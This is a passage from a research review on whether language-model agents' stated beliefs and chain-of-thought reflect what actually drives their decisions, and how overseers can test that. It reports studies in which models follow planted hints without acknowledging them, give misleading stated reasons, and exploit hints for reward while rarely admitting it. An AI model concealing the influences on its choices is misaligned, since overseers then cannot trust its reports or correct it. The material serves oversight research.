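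Wang and colleagues compared StateGraph with their own version of a rival memory system on fifty cases they had written. StateGraph was better at finding the beliefs that needed revision, scoring 6.9 points higher on F1 when the effect was one step away from the change and 26.0 points higher when it was three or more steps away. Fifty cases are too few to settle much, but explicit links would plausibly help most with long chains, where a model has more chances to make a mistake.

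For a short record and a strong current model, the evidence favours deleting the withdrawn assumption and having the model work out its conclusions again from everything that remains. The overseer can then compare the old and new conclusions. If the model is weaker, the history is long, or the record must show which assumption each decision rests on, a separate program should store and follow the links between assumptions and conclusions. The model should supply those links and look for alternative reasons it hadn't needed before. Using both methods would be sensible for important decisions. If the program keeps D after A1 is withdrawn but the model drops it, either the record contains a wrong link or the model has overlooked the absent engineer, and the overseer knows which entry to check.

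## Do stated beliefs match the model's internal states and its choices?

An agent could revise every entry in its record correctly and still misreport what it believes. If the server agent writes that it expects the upgrade to fail, nobody can look up its actual belief to check. Researchers instead compare a model's statements with something they can establish independently, such as a hint they planted in its prompt, the answer it later gives, or the pattern in its earlier choices. None of these is the belief itself, so the meaning of a mismatch depends on which one they used.

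### Hints planted in the prompt

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, for example by attributing an answer to a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in a similar test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

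Researchers ask each question with and without the hint, so they know what they changed. If the model switches to the answer that the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the switch, and a full account of the decision would mention the hint. An overseer could test the server agent in the same way by adding a note that a senior engineer favours waiting. If the agent then postpones an upgrade it would otherwise have run, its record should mention the note.

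Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of changed answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then by three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
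| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, rarely changed an answer. Claude judged that the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used explained little of the difference between models. Models acknowledged using a stolen answer key more often than repeating an answer they had supposedly given. Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

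The percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The judging method also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh when Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, but first under the other method, which accepted any matching keyword.

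Which text the overseer reads also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the same models' reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. The search is crude because it misses paraphrases and includes common words such as "source" and "pattern". Still, a belief record compiled from an agent's final answers would probably leave out influences that its reasoning mentions.

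### When an omission is a misreport

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any explanation has to leave things out. For example, the server agent might mention the failed test but not the senior engineer's note, although both affected its decision.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they followed it. They then tested the same explanations in two other ways. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one. In the other, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing any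 reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

These results show that an explanation can omit the hint and still contain reasoning that affects the answer, but not that the omission is harmless. An overseer who knew only about the failed test might replace the test server and be surprised when the agent still waited.

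Zaman and Srivastava also asked for 128 explanations per question. Suppose n of these follow the hint and c of those n mention it. The probability that at least one of k explanations, drawn at random from the n, mentions the hint is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor's hint, this probability averaged close to 0.9 for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. It barely rose with k when the hint was in tags or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions of the professor's hint are a matter of incompleteness.

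However, the measure rises with k even if a model mentions the hint only occasionally. If every explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning it, sixteen explanations would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. An overseer usually gets one explanation per decision, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. Overseers could therefore ask for several explanations of an important decision, because one may reveal an influence that the others omit.

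An unmentioned influence can also affect the whole text slightly. Because a hint might introduce a subtle bias that builds up gradually, *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how researchers can regenerate the reasoning from different points to find where the hint shifts the answer. The Friday habit might similarly make each sentence about the upgrade slightly more pessimistic than it would be on a Thursday, without producing any sentence that an overseer could identify as false.

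### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

A model's reasoning can also misrepresent how certain it is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the point at which a model could already give its final answer with the point at which its text revealed that answer. They used three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations up to a given point. Probes that read one token at a time failed, so the researchers used one that learns which of the earlier tokens to give weight to.
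- In forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and told the model to answer immediately.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On easy questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from early on, while the monitor caught up later. On hard science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. The table shows the average difference in rate of improvement between the monitor and each of the other two methods. A value near 0 means that the two methods being compared improved at similar rates.

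| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning lagged noticeably even on hard questions.

One easy question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted an answer that suited an older version. The prediction changed when the model noted in its reasoning that the question was about Python 3.

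In this experiment, the researchers treated the model's own final answer as its belief, so they could check every prediction. An accurate early prediction shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, and the model may not have settled on it yet. Forced answering is better evidence that the model has settled because the model gives the answer itself, but this could be a first guess that it would otherwise have gone on to check. Much of the checking was unnecessary on the easy questions, since stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of its original performance.

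Boppana and colleagues also looked for places where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These occurred in 2.0% of reasoning steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more, compared with 4.5% in the other responses. The researchers conclude that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty. But the difference is only about twofold, and they found no consistent relationship between the timing of these moments and changes in the probe's prediction. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that the server agent was undecided just because it wrote "wait, let me reconsider".

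The overseer could instead cut off the server agent's reasoning after a sentence or two and ask for a decision. If the agent already chooses to postpone, the reasons it would have written later probably didn't prompt that choice, though they might have confirmed it.

### Beliefs about hidden cards and opponents

Games let researchers compare a model's stated beliefs with facts the model can't see. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three games. In the first, the model repeatedly chose between two moves against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The second was a simplified form of poker, and the third was The Chameleon, in which all the players but one know a secret word and try to identify the player who doesn't.

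When the model chose its move, the researchers asked it about a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card. They also trained probes to predict the same fact from the model's activations. The probes were more accurate than the model's statements about the opponent's strategy, the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone), the opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The model's statements were more accurate only about the secret word. For that comparison, the researchers couldn't use their usual probes and instead measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's representation of each possible word, so the different result may reflect a weaker method.

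The other four results also depend on the probes used. The probes were trained on many games labeled with the correct answers, whereas the models received no such training before they answered. A probe might therefore learn what a pattern of bets reveals about an opponent's card even if the model never drew that conclusion. Sobotka and colleagues used simple linear probes, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Their results show that the activations contained useful information missing from the models' statements, but they are weaker evidence that a model believed one thing and said another. Similarly, a probe trained on the outcomes of past upgrades might predict a failure from error messages that the server agent had represented but not understood.

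The researchers also compared how the models' beliefs changed during a game with the changes required by the standard rule for updating probabilities. In early rounds, the beliefs read by the probes followed this rule more closely than the stated beliefs did. But the correlation between the changes in the probed beliefs and the required changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game, and by the third turn of the other two games. The changes also became smaller than the rule required. A probe that gives an overseer a good reading at the start of a long job could therefore mislead them later. This comparison does not show whether the internal beliefs guide the model's moves.

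In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had poker agents write down their beliefs as they played. Before each action, the agent wrote a short explanation and a structured list of claims about its situation. It also kept a profile of every opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. Some opponents were programs with fixed strategies, so the researchers knew which were more aggressive. Across six language models, the correlation between the agents' rankings of these programs and the correct ranking was 0.73 to 0.83 for aggressiveness and 0.50 to 0.92 for risk tolerance. The models may have interpreted "risk" differently, which would also be a problem for an overseer who reads the word in a record.

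Wang and colleagues audited the explanations by comparing them with the agent's action and with facts such as its chance of winning. Most explanations from the first round of betting passed. Once the dealer had revealed shared cards, many more contradicted the facts, gave an implausible justification, or left out a relevant belief, and the proportion stayed about the same for the rest of the hand. The audit was also less reliable in these later stages. Scores from the six auditor models had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.39 with those from a rule-based check, though the two methods didn't examine exactly the same evidence.

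TriEx calls an explanation faithful when it fits the action and the state of the game. The server agent would meet this weaker standard if it postponed out of habit but cited a test that really had failed. Such an audit is therefore more useful for finding bad explanations than for confirming good ones.

### The stated reason and the pattern of choices

Comparing a model's stated reasons with a large number of its decisions can reveal a pattern, whereas a single decision has many possible causes. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

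For each model and theme, the researchers fitted a formula to choices on 400 problems:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is how many levels better A is on attribute f, and β_f is the weight on f that best fits the model's choices. The driver of a predicted choice is the attribute whose β_f d_f most favours that choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2, so safety is the driver even though efficacy has the higher weight.

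On 100 new problems per theme, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute the models named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. This match rate is less impressive than it may seem, because a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would often be right. The chosen option is better on at most three attributes, so if the formula predicts the choice correctly and all its weights are positive, such a guess has at least a one in three chance of matching the driver.

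Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes had nearly equal influence. In a related analysis based on the choice the model made, the attribute it named differed from the one that contributed most in 42.0% of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11.0% where they were furthest apart. The models also did not name attributes arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced one drug attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

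Freedman and Toni then examined 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute that the formula identified as driving the choice changed the model's choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. The formula was therefore a better guide to what mattered than the models' statements, though the statements were still somewhat informative. The formula isn't ground truth, because it got about a fifth of the choices wrong.

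The title refers to the philosophical view that a belief consists of stable patterns of outward behaviour. On that view, there is no hidden belief that the formula could leave out. But the prompt supplied the facts about each option, so the weights in this experiment are closer to priorities than to beliefs about the world. They indicate how much safety matters to the model rather than how safe it thinks a drug is.

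An overseer could apply the same method to a few hundred of the server agent's past decisions. If the formula included the day of the week, it might reveal the Friday habit even though the agent never mentioned it. But someone would have to think to include the day, and the decisions would have to vary enough to separate its effect from those of other factors.

### Training models to report what drives their choices

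Researchers can give a model known priorities instead of having to infer its existing ones. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing the models the weights. They then estimated the learned weights from new choices the models made, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

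The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that best explained their choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Reports compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
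| The model's own weights for new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own weights for new characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models were trained on reports for half the characters and tested on the other half, so they couldn't memorise the answers. The best correlations are close to 0.80, the highest that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own decision weights.

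The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from common sense, and they couldn't see their earlier choices when they gave their reports. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, that training may have given the models stored knowledge about their preferences. A model could then recall that Macbeth values high ceilings without examining how it makes the choice. Such recall may not explain a decision that depends on something unusual. For example, a server agent that had learned "I care most about reliability" could still say so when it postponed an upgrade because it was Friday.

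The improvement for new characters could also be due to common sense, which may have shaped both the choices and the reports because no one had instilled those weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) suggests this explanation for the partly accurate reports that models gave before any training on preferences. Related work trains models to describe behaviours they have learned, but *Introspection Adapters* (2026) leaves open whether they do so by introspection in the strict sense.

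Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training on choices with Qwen3 models of different sizes. Early in training, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, already chose well. The priorities estimated from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those estimated priorities. Later in training, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report accurately, so good decisions are no evidence that an agent can explain them. The reports of two of the smaller models tended to be the reverse of the truth.

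How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where in the network they are stored. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a model with 14 billion weights, its reports were much more accurate than when they also trained later layers. They suggest that the model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put information into words to use it.

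This led Atkinson and colleagues to test whether the same parts of a model contribute to choosing and to reporting, which doesn't require anyone to read the reports. They added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each of the early and late versions of the largest model and taught both versions the preferences of the same new character. They repeated this for many characters and selected 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. They then scored how much each part of the adapter contributed to each task and compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Layer 38 contributed most to reporting in both groups. It also contributed most to choosing in the accurate reporters, but in the others layer 49 did.

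This is better evidence than accuracy alone about the source of a report, because it indicates whether the report and the choice draw on the same part of the network. So far, the evidence comes from one kind of task and from adapters that the researchers built to isolate a single preference. The Friday habit would be a natural target because training put it into the agent's weights, but researchers would first have to find which weights carry it. The method is less suited to A1 because the agent adopted it while working, so it exists only in the agent's notes and activations.

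## Does the recorded belief change what the system does?

An agent could report all its beliefs accurately and still not act on them. To find out whether an entry in the record affects a decision, an overseer can change that entry, keep everything else the agent sees the same, and check whether the decision changes as the new entry implies. For explaining why the agent acted, this test matters more than checking whether the record is true.

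Suppose the engineer is on site, so B1 is the server agent's only recorded reason to postpone. The overseer replaces B1 with "The upgrade will work on the live server" and has the agent choose again. Language models choose partly at random, so one run isn't enough. If the agent postpones in all ten runs with the original entry but upgrades in nine of ten with the new one, its decision depends on B1. The overseer should also reword the original B1 without changing its meaning. If that changes the decision too, the agent is reacting to the wording.

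The results are harder to interpret when the engineer is away and the record contains both B1 and B2. The table shows what four agents would do if the overseer replaced one or both entries with their opposites.

| What the agent acts on | Record unchanged | B1 reversed | B2 reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 or B2, either being enough | postpone | postpone | postpone | upgrade |
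| B1 only | postpone | upgrade | postpone | upgrade |
| B2 only | postpone | postpone | upgrade | upgrade |
| The Friday habit | postpone | postpone | postpone | postpone |

If the overseer edits one entry at a time, the agent in the first row looks the same as the agent with the Friday habit. So an entry with a backup reason can fail the test even though the agent used it. Reversing both entries distinguishes the two agents, but it doesn't show which reason the first agent used on Friday, since either reason alone would have been enough.

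A pass shows that the decision depends on B1 as written, but not why the agent wrote B1. The Friday habit might have led it to do so. A pass also doesn't show how much B1 matters. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that uses a list of the places an agent believes are open to predict where it will go. Marking the agent's destination as closed lowered the predicted probability of the agent going there very consistently, but only by 0.024 on average for agents the model hadn't seen before.

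The effect also depends on how far the edit moves the belief. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that reversing confident beliefs often changed a model's predicted action, while reversing uncertain ones hardly did. But reversing a confident belief moved it by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reversing an uncertain one moved it by at most 0.6, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the edits.

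### Changing the action without changing the choice

An entry can change behaviour in ways unrelated to what it implies. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested a robot that picks up a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. Both trays are empty by then, so the robot needs its memory to choose the right one. They built pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same scene, gave the robot's control program the memory from each history in turn, and compared the resulting movements.

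Swapping the memory changed the movement in all 64 pairs. However, the movement favoured the correct tray only 72.9% of the time, and it did so for both memories in all three repetitions in only 20 pairs. Many of the errors involved one target position, where the robot was right only 11.5% of the time. In a second task, the swap changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose. An overseer who counted any difference as a pass would have wrongly concluded that memory was guiding the choice. Similarly, the server agent might respond to an edit of B1 by postponing with a longer explanation.

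Stopping a test too early can hide the memory's effect on behaviour. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the robot's memory partway through a task and let it continue. When they did this early in the task, the robot's first movements favoured neither target, but it later went for the one in the new memory every time.

Editing a record's content is also a better test than deleting the whole record. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from full records of past tasks, from short lessons drawn from those tasks, or from both. Tampering with the full records usually reduced success, while corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant ones made little difference on most tasks. In one system that had only the lessons, removing them lowered the success rate, but replacing their text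 with meaningless characters had almost no effect. Removing the lessons would, on its own, have suggested that the agent was using what they said.

Part of Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that many of these lessons were too vague to guide a particular action. A specific entry such as A2 might have more influence.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how well an agent's actions fit its beliefs before trying to change anything. The language model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key in a nine-by-nine grid, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. It then reasoned and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 such decisions.

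To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes to read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They combined the results into a probability b(s) for each possible state s of the game, once just before the model began to reason and once just after it finished. For the first reading, they also made the model choose a move immediately, to get an action to compare with the beliefs.

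They estimated the model's values with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what an agent wants from what it chooses. It assigns each state a value g(s) so that the observed choices become as likely as possible, on the assumption that the agent tends to move towards states with higher values. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s, the belief-action gap for the chosen action is

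R = maxₐ′ Σₛ b(s) g(T(s, a′)) − Σₛ b(s) g(T(s, a))

The first term is the expected value of the best action given the beliefs, and the second is the expected value of the action the agent took. If the agent took the best action, the gap is zero.

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent is in cell X and 0.2 that it is in cell Y, and only two moves are worth considering. The values below are invented.

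| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 |
| Right | 2 | 7 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 |

An agent that moves right has a gap of 4 − 3 = 1. If it knew where it was, it could move up from X and right from Y, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4. Knowing its position would be worth 5.4 − 4 = 1.4. Okcu and colleagues report this amount separately, so the gap doesn't penalise an agent for being uncertain.

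| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After the model reasoned, its actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less certain. On states outside their training data, the probes' accuracy at identifying the exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the better fit doesn't simply come from a more precise picture of the grid. But the probes may have become less certain even if the model didn't, because the model might represent its position differently or elsewhere by the end of its reasoning. When the researchers asked the model directly about adjacent walls, the key and the door, its answers became slightly more certain once it had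 settled on a move.

The weakest part of the measurement is the estimate of the model's values. On states held out from training, it predicted only 45.2% of the model's actions after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimated values are wrong, an action may seem to conflict with the model's beliefs when it fits the model's actual priorities. An estimate that predicts choices better also tends to produce a smaller gap, so some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from a better estimate rather than a change in the agent. When the researchers trained the same method on the best moves instead of the model's own, it predicted 96.0% of moves. The activations contained enough information to identify good moves, but the method failed to predict most of the moves the model made.

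A few failures can be identified without estimating values. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The question might have led it to detect a wall it had missed, so even these cases don't prove that it had detected the wall when it moved.

#### When the model settles on a move

For 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose a move. Its choice changed six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. This fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that reasoning often continues after the answer is settled.

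When the model changed its preferred move, it rarely corrected what it said about its surroundings. Okcu and colleagues compared its answers to six questions before and after 682 such changes, and the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 cases. However, the questions covered only the four adjacent cells, the key and the door, so the model could have answered all six correctly and still changed its assessment of the route. An overseer whose record lists only simple facts could likewise miss the belief behind a decision.

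#### Editing the text and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. They also inserted the claim that the model's second choice was correct. The claim switched the choice every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

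Editing the activations near the end of the reasoning had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations for up to twelve tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases. Yet the researchers could use the same activations to predict fairly well how strongly the model favoured one move over the others.

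Neither experiment edited a belief. One inserted a sentence that named a move, which is closer to an instruction, and the other edited activations that the researchers had picked because they showed how settled the model's choice was. The results show that written reasoning can control a choice, but editing a belief, such as changing "the door is locked" to "the door is open", might have less effect. Activation edits can also work elsewhere, as the experiments with natural language autoencoders showed.

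In their games, Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs written into the prompt influenced the models' moves more than the models' internal beliefs did. But the models didn't play consistently better with written beliefs. In about 95% of games, a player who made the best use of the beliefs decoded from the model's activations would have earned more than the model did. A written record can therefore make an agent's actions easier to explain without improving them.

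### Notes that go out of date

A record that influences the agent can do harm once it is out of date. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. The first message listed which files were locked. Later messages indicated that a file's lock had changed but didn't give its new state, so the model had to work out the state from the history. The history always stayed in the prompt, but the researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether it could see its earlier reasoning.

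The table gives the percentage of attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Fresh reasoning, earlier reasoning removed | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Fresh reasoning, earlier reasoning kept | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Most of the benefit came from reasoning again before each command. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in episodes twice as long, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped models that didn't reason again, as long as their notes were still correct.

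To test what happens when a model's notes are out of date, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 cases for each model in which it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then announced that the file was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its notes and in 10 when it couldn't. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 errors to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had also changed earlier, and the model seemed to confuse the two announcements. Numbering the announcements halved the errors in a repeat of the test, from 26 to 13. This is a good reason to mark each entry in a belief record with the latest event it takes into account.

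#### A plan can outlast the belief behind it

Mouseli and Moayedi also ran a test close to the edit-one-entry test. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had Qwen3-8B reason about each. The model never moved the locked file when it used the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When they replaced that with its reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs.

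They then kept each model's own reasoning and changed only the explicit statements about the lock, from "locked" to "unlocked". None of these edits led either model to move the file. One edited text from Qwen3.5-9B listed the file as unlocked but still concluded that the model shouldn't touch it. The researchers had changed the belief but not the plan based on it, and the model seems to have followed the plan.

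The server agent's overseer could easily make this mistake by reversing B1 but leaving "Postpone the upgrade" in the record, because the agent may then just follow that recommendation. The overseer should also remove whatever the agent concluded from B1 and let it reason again. *Project Ariadne* (2026) similarly replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and regenerates all the later steps. New reasoning can vary by chance, so the overseer also needs to regenerate the reasoning from the original B1 for comparison.

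Even a correct belief may not lead to the right action. In another test, Mouseli and Moayedi gave the models an accurate table of every file's status immediately before the command. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B still aimed 32 of its 101 attempts at locked files, compared with 3 of 52 when it used its own reasoning. It had the correct information but often failed to apply the rule against moving locked files. More capable models might need less help with such a simple rule.

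### Scoring each memory by its effect

The same kind of test can help choose which memories to give an agent. In Srivastava (2026), *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a program has the model answer a question without any memory, with one memory m, and with an altered version of m. It then compares the scores of the answers:

utility(m) = score with m − score without memory

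stability(m) = score with m − score with altered m

The program keeps a memory if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. On 87 questions about long conversations, useful memories had an average utility of 0.307, compared with −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for deliberately misleading ones. Answers based on the selected memories scored 0.846, barely more than the 0.839 for ordinary retrieval by similarity. The method admitted none of the 54 misleading memories, while ordinary retrieval admitted nearly all of them. But this comparison favors the method, because it had access to labels that marked the misleading memories. It also needs the correct answer to score the memories, which an agent wouldn't have in actual use.

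An overseer can find out whether a memory changed a decision without knowing the correct answer. *ConMem* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without a memory, and a separate auditor classifies the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky.

Srivastava's method adds each memory to an empty context, whereas the edit-one-entry test changes one entry in a full record, so they miss different things. Suppose the server agent's record contains only A1, O1 and A2, and the agent draws its own conclusions from them. Removing any one entry changes nothing, because the agent still has another reason to postpone. If the overseer adds each entry to an empty record, A2 alone makes the agent postpone, but A1 and O1 still seem irrelevant because they affect the decision only together. For a short record, the overseer can try every combination. For a longer one, it would make sense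 to start with the sets of reasons the agent has linked to the decision.

### Making the record limit the choice

Designers can also build an agent so that its record restricts what it may do. Sun and colleagues used the card game Hanabi to compare this with only showing the model the record. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints, so they have to reason about what the others know. A belief graph recorded what each player knew about the cards. Five of the six test situations were easy enough that the graph made no difference. In the sixth, the player had to work out that a partner's hint was not a signal to play the card immediately.

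Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right move in that situation about 20% of the time, whether the graph in its prompt was correct, outdated, false or missing altogether. In another version, a planning program used the graph to work out the consequences of possible moves, and the model had to choose from a shortlist of the program's three best. It made the right move every time with this shortlist, but never with a random one.

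The older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did rely on the graph in its prompt. It was right 80% of the time with a correct graph, 10% without one, 12.5% with an outdated one and 4.2% with a false one. The same graph would have been a poor guide to why the stronger model chose a move.

Recommending a move was less reliable than restricting the model's choices. When Llama 3.1 70B saw the shortlist but could choose any move, it rejected the correct recommendation in 18 of 20 trials. It made the right move every time when it had no shortlist and when it had to choose from the shortlist. Two Gemini models rejected the recommendation at most 5% of the time.

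These trials were small, and the graph's summary included an instruction not to play the card, so the weaker model may partly have been following that instruction. The shortlist contained the results of a search as well as beliefs. Sun and colleagues' comparison with a random shortlist shows that the planner mattered, but a better test of the beliefs would be to change one in the graph and see whether the shortlist and the final move changed accordingly.

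The best way to make a record affect a decision is to have an ordinary program compute the decision from it, as a truth maintenance system can. For tasks that need a language model's judgement, a program can instead rule out actions that the record doesn't support. The server agent's program might allow it to postpone only if the record contains a current reason to expect a failure or to think that nobody could undo one. The Friday habit could then cause a delay only by leading the agent to record a false or exaggerated reason, which an overseer could find.

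A bottleneck like ABBEL's, or Agent-BRACE's looser version, is the next best option, though the agent may still ignore some entries. In either design, it would help to have the agent reason afresh from the current entries before acting, and to keep old plans out of the record unless the agent has checked that they still follow from those entries.

A system can control how an agent's beliefs change without controlling how the agent uses them. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a program stores an agent's credences, changes them only by a fixed rule of probability, and describes the current credence in the language model's prompt. An overseer can trace each credence back to the language model's interpretation of the evidence, but still has to test whether the model acts on the description.

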